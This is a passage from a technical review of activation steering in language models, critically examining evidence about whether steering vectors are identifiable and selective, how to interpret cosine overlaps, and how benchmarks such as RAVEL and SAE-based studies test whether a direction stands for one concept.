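Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments in the same paper that are relevant to this second kind of ambiguity. They computed a difference-in-means vector v for each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. They compared steering with v against steering with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, and used classifiers to score how strongly the replies showed the trait. Averaged over traits and ten random vectors, the two sets of scores differed by 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat differences below 0.2 as negligible.

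In this test they added the perpendicular vector to v and kept v at full strength, so the result shows that the trait scores hardly change when an unrelated vector is added. It doesn't show that a perpendicular vector can replace v. To show that, they would have had to steer with the perpendicular vector alone and find that it raised the trait about as much as v did. A further experiment covers 50 perpendicular directions per trait, but its description doesn't specify whether v was still present. If it wasn't, the small effects would mean that these directions did very little on their own.

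The additions did affect the logits. In a separate comparison, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as v. Steering with v moved the logits a certain distance from their normal values, and adding the perpendicular vector moved them a further 54 to 84 per cent of that distance in Llama and 85 to 105 per cent in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing v with a random vector moved the logits even more, by a factor of about 1.4 in Qwen. This is expected from geometry alone, because going from v to a perpendicular vector of equal length is a step √2, or about 1.4, times as long as adding that vector to v.

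So the outputs changed, while the trait scores stayed much the same. This is good evidence that you can't tell what else a vector does from a score for one trait, but it gives little support to the claim that the vectors were interchangeable.

Another of their experiments could support a stronger conclusion. They compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which the activations vary most. The overlaps between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations. But the comparison has no unsteered baseline, so the scores may have been similar because neither vector had much effect. This is a concern for sentiment in Llama, where the overlap was −0.54. If the effects were linear, pushing along the principal component should have worked partly against v.

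Some results don't fit the claim of equivalence. When Venkatesh and Kurapath varied the topic and genre of the prompts, adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores for truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations on the familiar prompts. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but their measure divides by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should make the difference look smaller.

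Braun provides cleaner evidence that different vectors can perform alike. He computed vectors using seven variations of the prompts, for instance adding instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, perhaps because they shared a component. In Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of probing and steering, a vector's overlap with the difference in means largely predicted its effect.

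### What would make the vector identifiable

*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apparently an earlier version of the same paper, lists assumptions that would allow a researcher to recover the vector after all:

- The concepts vary independently of one another.
- The representation is sparse, for example because only a few concepts change between any two examples.
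- The vector holds up across several different kinds of data.
- The vector is consistent across layers.

These assumptions help rule out candidates. Suppose polite emails are formal in one collection and casual in another. Formality can then contribute little to a vector that must reflect the same difference in both. An inert addition is harder to rule out because it doesn't affect the output in either collection. A researcher needs an assumption about the activations themselves, such as independence or sparsity, to exclude it.

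The later version of the paper calls for constraints like these but does not test independence, sparsity or invariance across data. It reports that the ambiguity persisted across three kinds of prompt, but this is a weaker test than computing a single vector that has to work for all three. Independence would also fail for column addition, because the column sum and the carry determine the result digit.

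### What an average can hide

Suppose pushing activations along a direction raises the logit of the intended answer by 2 on 70 per cent of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average rise is 1.1, the same as if the logit had risen by 1.1 on every prompt. The direction's name suggests a consistent effect, but the average alone doesn't show whether the effect is consistent.

Mixed effects of this kind are common in steering. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that a substantial share of prompts were "anti-steerable", meaning that the vector pushed the answer the wrong way. This was partly because models favour certain answers, such as "A" over "B", even when the vector comes from data that balances the letters. Each behaviour was also similarly steerable in two different models, so the cause probably lies largely in the behaviours or the datasets.

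Braun looked for that cause in 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. One question in the set on short-sightedness offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. He gave Llama 2-7B-Chat each question twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the other. He averaged the difference between the two layer 13 activations over 250 questions to get the steering vector. He then steered the model on 500 new questions and recorded the change in the logit of the intended answer relative to the other.

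Two properties of the training activations predicted how well the vector would work. One was the overlap between the vector and the activation difference for each question. In the sets that steered best, these differences mostly pointed the same way as the vector, while in the worst sets they were scattered and some were perpendicular to it. Sets with higher overlap had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

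The other was how well the vector separated the two classes of activation. Braun projected every activation on the vector and computed

d′ = (difference between the two class averages) / (typical standard deviation within a class)

If the projections are normally distributed, a d′ of 1 means that a random activation with the behaviour has a higher projection than a random one without it about 76 per cent of the time. With a d′ of 3, this rises to 98 per cent. Behaviours with a higher d′ were easier to steer.

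A vector can be very stable and still describe individual examples badly. For example, each question's difference might have length 1 and a cosine similarity of only 0.2 with a shared direction, with the rest pointing somewhere different for every question. Averaging over 250 questions shrinks the unshared part from 0.98 to about 0.06, while the shared part stays at 0.2. The average then has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the shared direction. Repeating the procedure on new questions would give nearly the same vector, even though most of the difference within any one pair is unrelated to that vector.

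Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence fits this conclusion but is a correlation across datasets in one model. Scattered differences could also arise if the label covers several concepts, each with a good direction of its own. Hiramatsu and colleagues' "unsafe" direction, with its parts for hacking, explosives and disinformation, is probably an example. A curved representation needs a different kind of intervention, while an overly broad label needs to be split.

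High agreement between examples doesn't guarantee a correct name either. If every polite email in a dataset is also more formal than its rude counterpart, the differences will all point the same way and steering may work on every prompt, but the direction will still mix politeness with formality.

An average effect can be near zero because large effects in opposite directions cancelled out. That probably didn't happen when Dalton tried to steer the carry in Olmo, where the average effect was close to zero. If the interval reported for the earlier version of the model is an ordinary confidence interval over the 73 problems, effects on individual problems had a standard deviation of only about 0.03 nats, a change of about 3 per cent in the odds.

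### When control is enough

People who only want to control a model can accept much of this uncertainty. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limitation they found "representational, not functional", since their vectors still shifted behaviour as intended. If a vector reliably makes a customer-service model more polite, its owner may not care whether the network normally uses that direction. Having several effective vectors can even help, because the owner can pick the one with the fewest side effects.

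When the goal is to control a model, the share of prompts on which steering backfires matters more than the average effect. Researchers also need to measure side effects directly. In Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments, adding random vectors barely changed the trait scores but changed the logits substantially, and some of those changes might matter to a user.

A name needs to be correct when someone uses it to predict what will happen on untested inputs. Suppose an engineer has a vector that changes a model's answer to 48 + 35 from 83 to 73, and calls it a vector for removing the carry into the tens. In 4728 + 3275 = 8003, removing that carry should also change the hundreds and thousands digits, giving 7993. If the vector only changes the tens digit, the model will answer 8093 instead.

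## How much does partial overlap with another concept matter?

Suppose a researcher finds a carry direction in a network that adds. Pushing activations along this direction strongly affects the answer, but the direction has an overlap of 0.3 with one for the result digit. Neither the strong effect nor the overlap is enough to decide whether to keep the name "carry". The overlap measures how much of the push lies along the result-digit direction. To know how much of the effect comes from that part, we also need to know how strongly the output responds to it.

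### What a cosine means in thousands of dimensions

In thousands of dimensions, nearly all random pairs of directions are almost perpendicular, whereas in three dimensions, half of all random pairs have a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5. *Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) explains that the cosine of two random vectors in n dimensions averages 0 and has a variance of 1/n, so its typical size is 1/√n. With 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

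An overlap of 0.1 in this space is therefore about six times the chance level, which is good evidence that the two directions are related. But moving one unit along the first direction moves the activation only 0.1 units along the second, which accounts for 1 per cent of the movement's squared length.

If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, a displacement along one has a component along the other with half its length and a quarter of its squared length. Papers may call either figure the "overlap". For example, *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) defines the overlap of two subspaces by squared length, so these two directions would have an overlap of 0.25.

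A small overlap can still be larger than chance would produce. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) compared probe directions for four values with steering directions for the same values. The twelve cosines were between 0.01 and 0.09, which they describe as comparable to chance. In their simulation, though, 95 per cent of random pairs had a cosine below 0.031, ignoring the sign, and half of the twelve cosines were above that. The largest, 0.093, is about six times the typical chance level, although the overlap accounts for less than 1 per cent of either direction's squared length.

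Random vectors are also often the wrong baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so differences between unrelated sets of activations tend to overlap more than random vectors do. If the variation were spread evenly over only 100 dimensions, the chance level of overlap would be 0.1.

The way researchers build directions can raise the baseline further. Suppose they subtract the same neutral average c from two other averages, a and b. If a, b and c are perpendicular and equally long, a − c and b − c have a cosine of 0.5 because both contain −c, even though a and b themselves have a cosine of 0. Directions built in the same way for unrelated concepts would give a better baseline.

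Published overlaps are often far above the random level. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports an average cosine of 0.23 between steering vectors for the 100 classes of an image dataset, so an overlap of 0.3 would be unremarkable among vectors like these. The cosine was 0.84 for dolphins and sharks and 0.91 for beetles and cockroaches.

### The choice of inner product

A cosine also depends on the inner product, the rule that turns two vectors into a number and so defines lengths and angles. The usual (Euclidean) inner product multiplies corresponding entries and adds the results. Park and colleagues show that training a language model doesn't single out this inner product for the vectors that produce its output.

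Two networks with identical outputs can have different cosines between the same two concept directions. At the end of a network, the logit of a word is the dot product of a context vector and a word vector. Suppose the context vector is (2, 3), switching the next word from English to French changes the word vector by (1, 0), and switching it from male to female changes it by (0, 1). The logit then changes by 2 or by 3, and the two directions have a cosine of 0. If another network has the context vector (2, 1) and the changes are (1, 0) for French and (1, 1) for female, the logit again changes by 2 or by 3, but the cosine is 0.71. Park and colleagues prove that any invertible linear transformation of the word vectors can be undone in this way by transforming the context vectors.

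Their solution is to choose an inner product that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same, as language and gender can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that makes all such pairs perpendicular. The version they use is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. For example, if word vectors have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular under the Euclidean rule but have a cosine of −0.6 under this one. The formula rests on the assumption that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one concept gives no information about its value for a separable one. This assumption still leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1.

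They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but related ones, such as different verb forms, overlapped. They then used the formula to build steering vectors. Adding the male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but didn't change how likely "King" was relative to "king". This is better evidence of selectivity than any cosine because it measures the effect on the other concept, capitalization.

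*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats near-zero values under this inner product as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, but other work gives reasons to doubt this. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this line of research, the perpendicular pattern appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that a related pattern, in which a specific concept adds something perpendicular to its parent category, can arise from word statistics alone. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that directions derived from the causal inner product did not measurably help map representations between languages in 17 models.

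Park and colleagues also don't address the intermediate layers, where researchers look for most directions, including the carry. We can't simply use their formula there, because it relies on the covariance of the word vectors, which describes only the output.

Probes are also hard to compare with steering vectors because the two are different kinds of object, as Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If we double one coordinate of every activation, the matching entry of a steering vector doubles too, but the probe's weight must halve to give the same reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it, unless both vectors have lengths close to 1. The tiny cosines that Pan and colleagues found between probes and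 steering vectors are therefore weak evidence that the two concern different concepts.

The choice of coordinates matters even more inside attention heads. Yao and colleagues show that rescaling the vectors a head compares need not change the network's function, so the cosines between them aren't properties of the model. That objection doesn't apply to the residual stream, but a researcher who reports an overlap should still say which inner product they used and check whether another gives a different conclusion.

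### Splitting the effect

The effect of a given push doesn't depend on the inner product, because we find it by running the network. We can therefore ask how much of it comes from each part of the push. Let u be the tested direction, w the rival direction, and θ the angle between them. Then

u = cos θ · w + sin θ · r

where r is a direction perpendicular to w. Let the sensitivity along a direction be the change in the output per unit of push along it. For small pushes, the changes add up:

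effect of u = cos θ × (sensitivity along w) + sin θ × (sensitivity along r)

Two cases show how little the overlap determines on its own:

| Overlap of u with w | Sensitivity along w | Sensitivity along r | Effect of the w part | Effect of the r part | Share due to w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 76% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3.00 | 0% |

When the overlap is 0.3, the rival concept makes up 9 per cent of the direction's squared length but produces three quarters of the effect, whereas at 0.8 it makes up 64 per cent and produces none. The total effects are similar, at 3.95 and 3.00, so we can't tell from a strong effect whether the rival concept is producing it. We can't tell from a small cosine either.

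If the sensitivities along w and r are both positive, the rival accounts for more than half of the effect when the sensitivity along w is more than tan θ times the sensitivity along r. The value of tan θ is about 10 for an overlap of 0.1, 3.2 for 0.3, 1.7 for 0.5 and 0.75 for 0.8. A small overlap is therefore reassuring only if we have reason to think that the output isn't far more sensitive along w than along r.

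When a network adds numbers, we often have reason to think that it is more sensitive to a result-digit direction than to a carry direction. Near the end of the network, a push along a result-digit direction acts almost directly on the digit logits. A push along a pure carry direction might do very little there, because the network may already have used the carry. A "carry direction" with a small result-digit component could then flip answers solely because of that component. In an earlier layer, where the network has computed the carry but not yet the digit, it could be more sensitive to the carry direction.

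The two effects can also have opposite signs. With an overlap of 0.5 and sensitivities of −4 and 5, the w part lowers the output by 2 and the r part raises it by 4.3. The total change of 2.3 doesn't show that the two effects partly cancel.

Several modest overlaps can also add up. If a direction has a cosine of 0.3 with each of ten mutually perpendicular directions for other concepts, those ten together account for 90 per cent of its squared length.

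The split depends on the inner product, which determines which directions count as perpendicular. A different inner product moves some of the effect from one part to the other without changing the total. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) instead proposes choosing the push by its effects. Its method, "dual steering", changes the target concept while disturbing the rest of the output distribution as little as possible. In an illustration from the paper, ordinary steering also makes the unrelated word "friend" more likely, and dual steering avoids this.

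The rival direction, w, also has to be chosen independently of the output being measured. If w is the direction to which the output is most sensitive, then by definition the output has zero sensitivity to r, and w accounts for the whole effect of any small push. For example, if we used the final layer's weights for logit(5) − logit(4) as w, every direction there that turns a 4 into a 5 would appear to do so through w, whatever that direction represents.

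### Testing the parts separately

To find out which part does the work, a researcher can run the network with each part alone:

1. Push by a chosen amount, α, along u.
2. Push by α cos θ along w.
3. Push by α sin θ along r.
4. Push along several random directions by each of these amounts.

In every run, the researcher should measure both the named concept and its rival. With α = 10 and an overlap of 0.3, the pushes are 10 units along u, 3 along w and 9.5 along r, so each part has the same strength as it has inside u. Pushing 10 units along w would exaggerate its contribution more than threefold. Rescaling r to full length can also mislead, especially when the overlap is large. At an overlap of 0.8, it would lengthen the r part from 6 to 10 units, and the extra length alone might make the effect stronger. This was the problem with the "unsafe" vector from which Hiramatsu and colleagues removed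 a rejection part.

The test is most informative on inputs where changing one concept gives a different output from changing the other. In 4728 + 3275, for example, removing the carry into the tens gives 7993, while changing only the tens digit gives 8093. If the r part alone gives 7993 and random pushes of the same length don't, the overlap with the result digit can't explain the effect. If only the w part has an effect, and it gives 8093, "carry direction" is the wrong name.

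The parts' effects may not add up when the pushes are large. Pan and colleagues estimate that, in their experiments, a linear approximation was accurate only for pushes shorter than 1 per cent of the activation's length, whereas useful steering needed about 15 per cent. Suppose the w part alone raises a logit by 1, the r part alone also raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 5. Adding the w part to the unsteered network raises the logit by 1, but removing it from the full push lowers the logit by 4. Neither figure is a more correct measure of the w part's contribution. The runs listed above provide both figures, so a researcher can report them and treat the difference as an interaction between the parts.

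Removing w also removes content that the two concepts share. Suppose politeness consists of courteous phrases plus an absence of slang, and formality consists of long words plus an absence of slang. If these three ingredients are perpendicular and equally strong, the two concepts have an overlap of 0.5. Subtracting from politeness its projection on formality leaves:

courteous phrases + ½ (absence of slang) − ½ (long words)

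Projecting out formality removes half of the shared ingredient, which belongs to politeness as much as to formality. The remaining direction also pushes the text away from long words, which the original direction didn't do. If the remaining direction has less effect on politeness, the missing half of the shared ingredient may be the reason, so the drop wouldn't show that the original direction worked through formality. Removing formality more thoroughly makes this problem worse. *SwordBench* (2026) discusses a method that keeps projecting out directions until a linear classifier can no longer detect the concept, and warns that it may badly damage correlated concepts.

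The estimate of w may itself be mixed, for the same reasons as u. Suppose the formality direction comes from a comparison in which the formal emails are also more polite, with a gap of 1 for formality and 0.5 for politeness. A pure politeness direction would then have an overlap of 0.45 with it and would look contaminated. Applying the w part alone would also raise politeness, because w contains politeness.

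Balancing the examples for politeness would fix this, but arithmetic ties the result digit to the carry and the column sum, so no contrast can isolate it. If removing w also removes the effect, we therefore learn only that something in w mattered. We learn more if the r part still works, provided the output shows a changed carry and not just a changed digit.

Researchers can also compare the effects of two directions instead of the directions themselves. Hiramatsu and colleagues converted a model's replies with and without steering into vectors that represent their meaning, then measured the cosine between the shifts that different steering vectors caused. Two steering vectors that are almost perpendicular inside the network can still shift the replies in the same way, and the cosine between the steering vectors would not show this.

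### Spillover in value steering

Pan and colleagues studied a practical case where overlap matters. They wanted to steer answers to climate questions towards one of four values (scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations) without affecting the other three. For each value, they built a contrast direction, the difference in means between a prompt that gave the model a suitable persona, such as an environmental justice advocate, and a neutral prompt. They also trained probes to detect which values a question involved.

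They report overlaps of 0.70 to 0.85 between steering directions built from contrasts and below 0.20 between probe directions, but their full results show a wider range. In Llama-3.1-8B, overlaps were 0.58 to 0.80 for contrast directions and as low as 0.14 for directions from single pairs of prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the model used in their main experiment, overlaps were 0.54 to 0.87 for contrast directions and −0.12 to 0.21 for probe directions.

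Much of the overlap between the four contrast directions comes from a component they all share. Pan and colleagues interpret this component as a general tendency to be opinionated. But all four directions come from subtracting the same neutral prompt, which can produce a large overlap by itself. Comparing them with directions for unrelated personas, such as a chef, would show how much of the shared component has to do with values.

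To measure the effects, a language model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and judged which put more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is the share of comparisons that the steered answer won on the intended value. Spillover is its average share on the other three. Ties count as half, so 50 per cent means no change overall. The net effect is the target effect minus the spillover. These are the results for 200 questions in Llama-3.2-3B:

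| Directions | Overlaps | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.54 to 0.87 | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Probe | −0.12 to 0.21 | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points |
| Contrast, corrected | | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

This comparison doesn't support Pan and colleagues' claim that the overlaps predict how much spillover a set of directions will produce. The contrast directions overlapped far more than the probe directions, but both sets produced about the same spillover, close to 50 per cent. If emphasis had simply followed the projections, the contrast directions should have produced spillover of about 54 per cent. The probe directions, which Pan and colleagues call "causally inert", steered as well as the uncorrected contrast directions in this model.

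The paper didn't test whether pairs of values with more overlap had more spillover, and its results by target are mixed. In Llama-3.2-3B, the accuracy direction overlapped least with the others but had the most spillover (50.7 per cent, against 47.1 to 49.9 for the rest). In Qwen2.5-7B, where spillover was well above 50 per cent, accuracy again overlapped least but had the least spillover (54.3 per cent, against 55.9 to 59.2). The Qwen result is what one would expect if overlap mattered, but the comparison involves four values and 50 questions. Accuracy also differs from the other values in meaning, which could reduce spillover regardless of overlap.

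The correction sets how far to push along each direction so that the combined push has the requested projection on each one. Suppose two directions have an overlap of 0.8 and we want a projection of 1 on the first and 0 on the second. We then push 2.78 units along the first and −2.22 units along the second. The combined push is the remainder r from the split above, lengthened from 0.6 to 1.67 units so that its projection on the first direction is 1.

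The correction raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points. Most of the gain came from a fall in spillover, from about 50 per cent to 42.9 per cent, while the target effect hardly changed. On average, the other values had not risen before the correction, so it made the answers emphasise them less than the unsteered model did. This fits the politeness example, in which removing formality left a push away from long words. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the user wants the other values left alone or played down.

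Human raters saw a different pattern in 240 comparisons. On the intended value, they preferred the steered answer 15 per cent of the time without the correction and 33 per cent with it. On the other values, they did so 12 per cent of the time without it and 14 per cent with it, so spillover did not fall as Pan and colleagues had expected. These rates do not separate ties from preferences for the unsteered answer, so a shift between the two could go undetected.

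More overlap didn't mean a larger gain either. In a second experiment on medical ethics, where the directions overlapped much less, the correction raised the net effect by 11.7 points, compared with 8.1 for climate. The correction did worse than ordinary steering when the user wanted two closely related values together. For social justice and future generations, which had an overlap of 0.87, ordinary steering had a net effect of 15.5 points and corrected steering 3.5.

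Some of the gain might come from a longer push. The published overlaps imply that the other three directions account for 79 per cent of the squared length of the social justice direction. After they are removed, the push must be about 2.2 times as long to restore the original projection onto the social justice direction. None of the nine methods that Pan and colleagues compared used random directions as a control. Steering with the remaining part at its original strength, and separately with the removed part, would show how much the overlap contributed.

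## How can one test whether a direction stands for one concept?

The basic test is to push activations along the direction and measure the named concept together with every other concept that might explain the effect. A direction is selective if the named concept changes and the others don't. Researchers can make this test stricter. In order of strength, they can:

1. State the rival concepts beforehand. Otherwise, someone who sees a "happiness" vector make a model more compliant can decide afterwards that compliance is part of happiness.
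2. Build examples in which the rivals come apart, such as emails that are polite but casual, or formal but rude.
3. Measure the effect on every rival as well as on the target.
4. Compare the effects with those of random directions, using pushes of the same length (or norm).
5. Look for a double dissociation, in which one direction moves concept A but not B, and a second direction moves B but not A.
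6. Repeat the test on new data.

### What should stay the same?

The researcher needs to predict how each rival concept will respond to the intervention, because changing one concept can legitimately change another. In column addition, removing a carry should change the result digit but not the column sum. A test that required nothing but the carry to change would therefore reject a perfect carry direction. Consequences are harder to tell from rivals when the concepts are less precisely defined. A model that becomes more honest about its mistakes will probably also apologise more often, and the researcher has to decide before the experiment whether that counts against naming the direction "honesty".

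Showing that a push does not change a rival concept takes many prompts. If the rival stays unchanged on all 50 prompts tested, the push could still change it on up to about 6 per cent of prompts in general (the usual rule of thumb puts the 95 per cent limit at 3/n, where n is the number of prompts tested). Testing more rivals also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 17 independent tests and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm on each, a perfectly selective direction has a 58 per cent chance of failing at least one.

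### A table of directions and concepts

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the average change in three scores, in standard deviations, when someone steers a model that writes emails. All the steering vectors have the same length.

| Push along | Politeness | Formality | Length of email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness direction | +1.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Formality direction | +0.7 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
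| Length direction | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Random directions | 0.0 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.1 | −0.3 ± 0.1 |

Random pushes also shorten the emails by 0.3, so the same drop under the politeness direction isn't due to politeness. Politeness and length show a double dissociation, because neither direction affects the concept the other is named for any more than random pushes do.

Pushing along the politeness direction changes formality no more than a random push might, but pushing along the formality direction raises politeness by 0.7. The name "formality direction" is therefore doubtful, unless the researcher predicted that more formal emails would also be more polite.

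The second row still makes the first more convincing because it shows that the formality score can respond: an equally long push along the formality direction raises it by 1.0. Without that result, the small effect of the politeness direction on formality could mean that the score hardly responds to anything. A double dissociation is stronger evidence than a single dissociation because it provides this check for both scores.

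### Changing a city's continent but not its language

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this kind of selectivity. It covers five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs, with several attributes for each. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

A test takes a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces part of the activation at the last token of "Paris" with the same part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the model now answers "Asia", that part affects the continent. The same replacement in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. RAVEL turns this into two scores:

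- Cause is the share of replacements that change the target attribute to the other entity's value.
- Iso (for isolation) is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes.

It is easy to do well on one of them alone. Replacing the whole activation changes the continent but tends to change the language too, while replacing nothing leaves every other attribute intact and never changes the continent. Huang and colleagues found that replacing more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. These are some of their results for cities in Llama2-7B, tested on cities that the methods had not seen in training:

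| Method | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | 23.7% | 81.9% | 52.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 73.0% | 51.3% | 62.1% |
| Multi-task DAS | 57.1% | 89.8% | 73.4% |

Ordinary DAS is trained only to change the target, so nothing in its training penalises changes to other attributes. The multi-task version, which Huang and colleagues introduced, is also trained to keep the others fixed. On average the SAE looks selective but weak, but its features for language and country failed in quite different ways. The language features changed the language only 5 per cent of the time, so their high Iso score of 91.8 per cent is little evidence that they are selective. The country features changed the country 70 per cent of the time but left the other attributes alone only 40 per cent of the time.

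The model was right about 95 per cent of the time without any intervention, so replacing nothing would give an Iso of about 95 per cent and an average of the two scores of about 48. Across all five kinds of entity, the SAE averaged 48.6 per cent on unseen entities and a method based on probes averaged 48.8, so neither did noticeably better than replacing nothing. Multi-task DAS averaged 60.1.

Some pairs of attributes were much easier to separate than others. Multi-task DAS found one subspace of the activation for continent and another for language, and each attribute could change without the other. This comes close to a double dissociation, but between subspaces rather than single directions, since even the small subspaces in these experiments had dozens of dimensions. The training objective also favored subspaces that left other attributes unchanged. The result is therefore good evidence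 that one can change the two attributes separately, but weaker evidence that the network itself processes them as separate units.

This approach could not separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, so the problem probably lies in the model or the data rather than in any one method. For country and language, the test itself may also be part of the problem. If the model derives a city's language from its country in a later layer, changing only the country should also change the language, and Iso would count this as a failure.

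The result also depends on the layer tested. For the country subspace, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so testing only an early layer would have given a much worse score.

RAVEL also shows why a test on "new data" should specify what is new. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to read Nobel laureates' years of birth from layer 7 activations. The probes were close to 100 per cent accurate on new sentences about the same laureates, but only 1 per cent accurate on laureates outside the training set. They had presumably learned to recognise particular people, which testing only on new sentences would not have revealed.

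### Features that track one concept and move several

One might hope to skip the interventions and choose features that respond to only one concept. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether such features are also selective when someone steers with them. (Aaron Mueller also led the benchmark that looked for a carry in Llama and Gemma.)

They used a set of grammar rules to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with four known concepts:

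- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is in the active voice and present tense, has positive sentiment, and is about science. Because a program generated the sentences, the researchers knew every label and could control how often two concepts occurred together. They raised the correlation between positive sentiment and science from zero to one.

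They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and extracted features with linear probes and several kinds of SAE. Three of the SAEs were trained on activations and differ in the method used to determine which features are active (ReLU, Top-K and SpADE). A fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder of Joshi and colleagues, was trained on differences between activations. They also tried publicly available SAEs trained on ordinary text.

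Mueller and colleagues first measured how well the features tracked the concepts, using the mean correlation coefficient. This is the average correlation between each concept and the feature that correlates best with it. Probes did best on this measure until the correlation in the training data reached about 0.9, and shift autoencoders were generally among the best of the other methods.

A second set of measures asks where the information is:

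- Disentanglement is high if each feature helps to predict only one concept.
- Completeness is high if each concept depends on only one feature.
- Informativeness is high if a classifier can predict the concepts from the features.
- Explicitness is high if a simple classifier is enough.

A feature's disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of its importance across the concepts, with the entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1. With four concepts, a feature that matters equally for all of them scores 0, one that matters for a single concept scores 1, and one whose importance is split 90:10 between two concepts scores 0.77.

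All the SAEs scored high on everything except completeness. Most features tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy. Judging by these scores, steering with a feature should change only one concept.

It didn't. For each concept value, such as "past tense", Mueller and colleagues took the feature with the strongest estimated influence on it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. Probes at the model's final layer then measured how the probability of every concept value changed. The selectivity score was

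selectivity = |change in log-probability of the target| / sum of |changes in log-probability of the values of other concepts|

A second score, independence, divides the effect of a concept's own feature on that concept by the total effect of the other concepts' features on the same concept.

Steering raised the intended concept, as expected, but often changed unrelated ones too. The scores cover three kinds of SAE in two models, at a low and a high correlation in the training data. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of these twelve combinations and 0.62 in the other. The most selective feature in each combination scored between 0.61 and 2.74. Average independence was between 0.21 and 0.42.

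These scores look worse than they are because the denominator adds up the changes in all the values that belong to other concepts, which are 7 to 9 of the 11 concept values. If every value changed equally, selectivity would be between 0.11 and 0.14. A score of 0.3 means that the other values changed, on average, 37 to 48 per cent as much as the target. The sum also counts some side effects twice, since a push towards the past tense raises "past" and lowers "present". Even so, side effects this large are hard to reconcile with naming a feature after a single concept.

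Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the pattern was much the same at correlations of 0.1 and 0.9.

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined effect on a concept's log-odds was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, and this sum accounted for 93 to 100 per cent of the variation. The researchers call features whose effects add in this way disjoint, and conclude that features can operate in separate subspaces even when each affects many concepts.

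For example, suppose an activation has two axes, and the output's sentiment score rises by 1 for each unit along the first and by 0.5 for each unit along the second. If the feature that best tracks tense lies along the second axis, steering with it still changes sentiment, even though it is perpendicular to the first axis.

The additive effects are weaker evidence that the subspaces are separate, because in any linear system the effects of two pushes add up even if both are along the same direction. The result rules out large interactions between the features, but it doesn't establish that they occupy different parts of the space. The practical conclusion doesn't depend on whether they do, since the side effects were there either way.

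Two features of the design may have enlarged the measured side effects. The push was far outside the range of normal activations, so it may have disturbed the model in general. Random pushes of the same length would show how much of the change came from this general disturbance. The final-layer probes may also have been inaccurate on steered activations, even though they were accurate on ordinary sentences and at chance on concepts other than their own. Mueller and colleagues also acknowledge that the test was narrow because it used four concepts and computer-generated sentences.

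### A reasoning direction or a preferred answer?

Some rival explanations of a direction have nothing to do with meaning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos examine a vector that seemed to repair the reasoning of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. For example, "Bob is a friend of Alice" follows from "Alice is a friend of Bob", while "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob".

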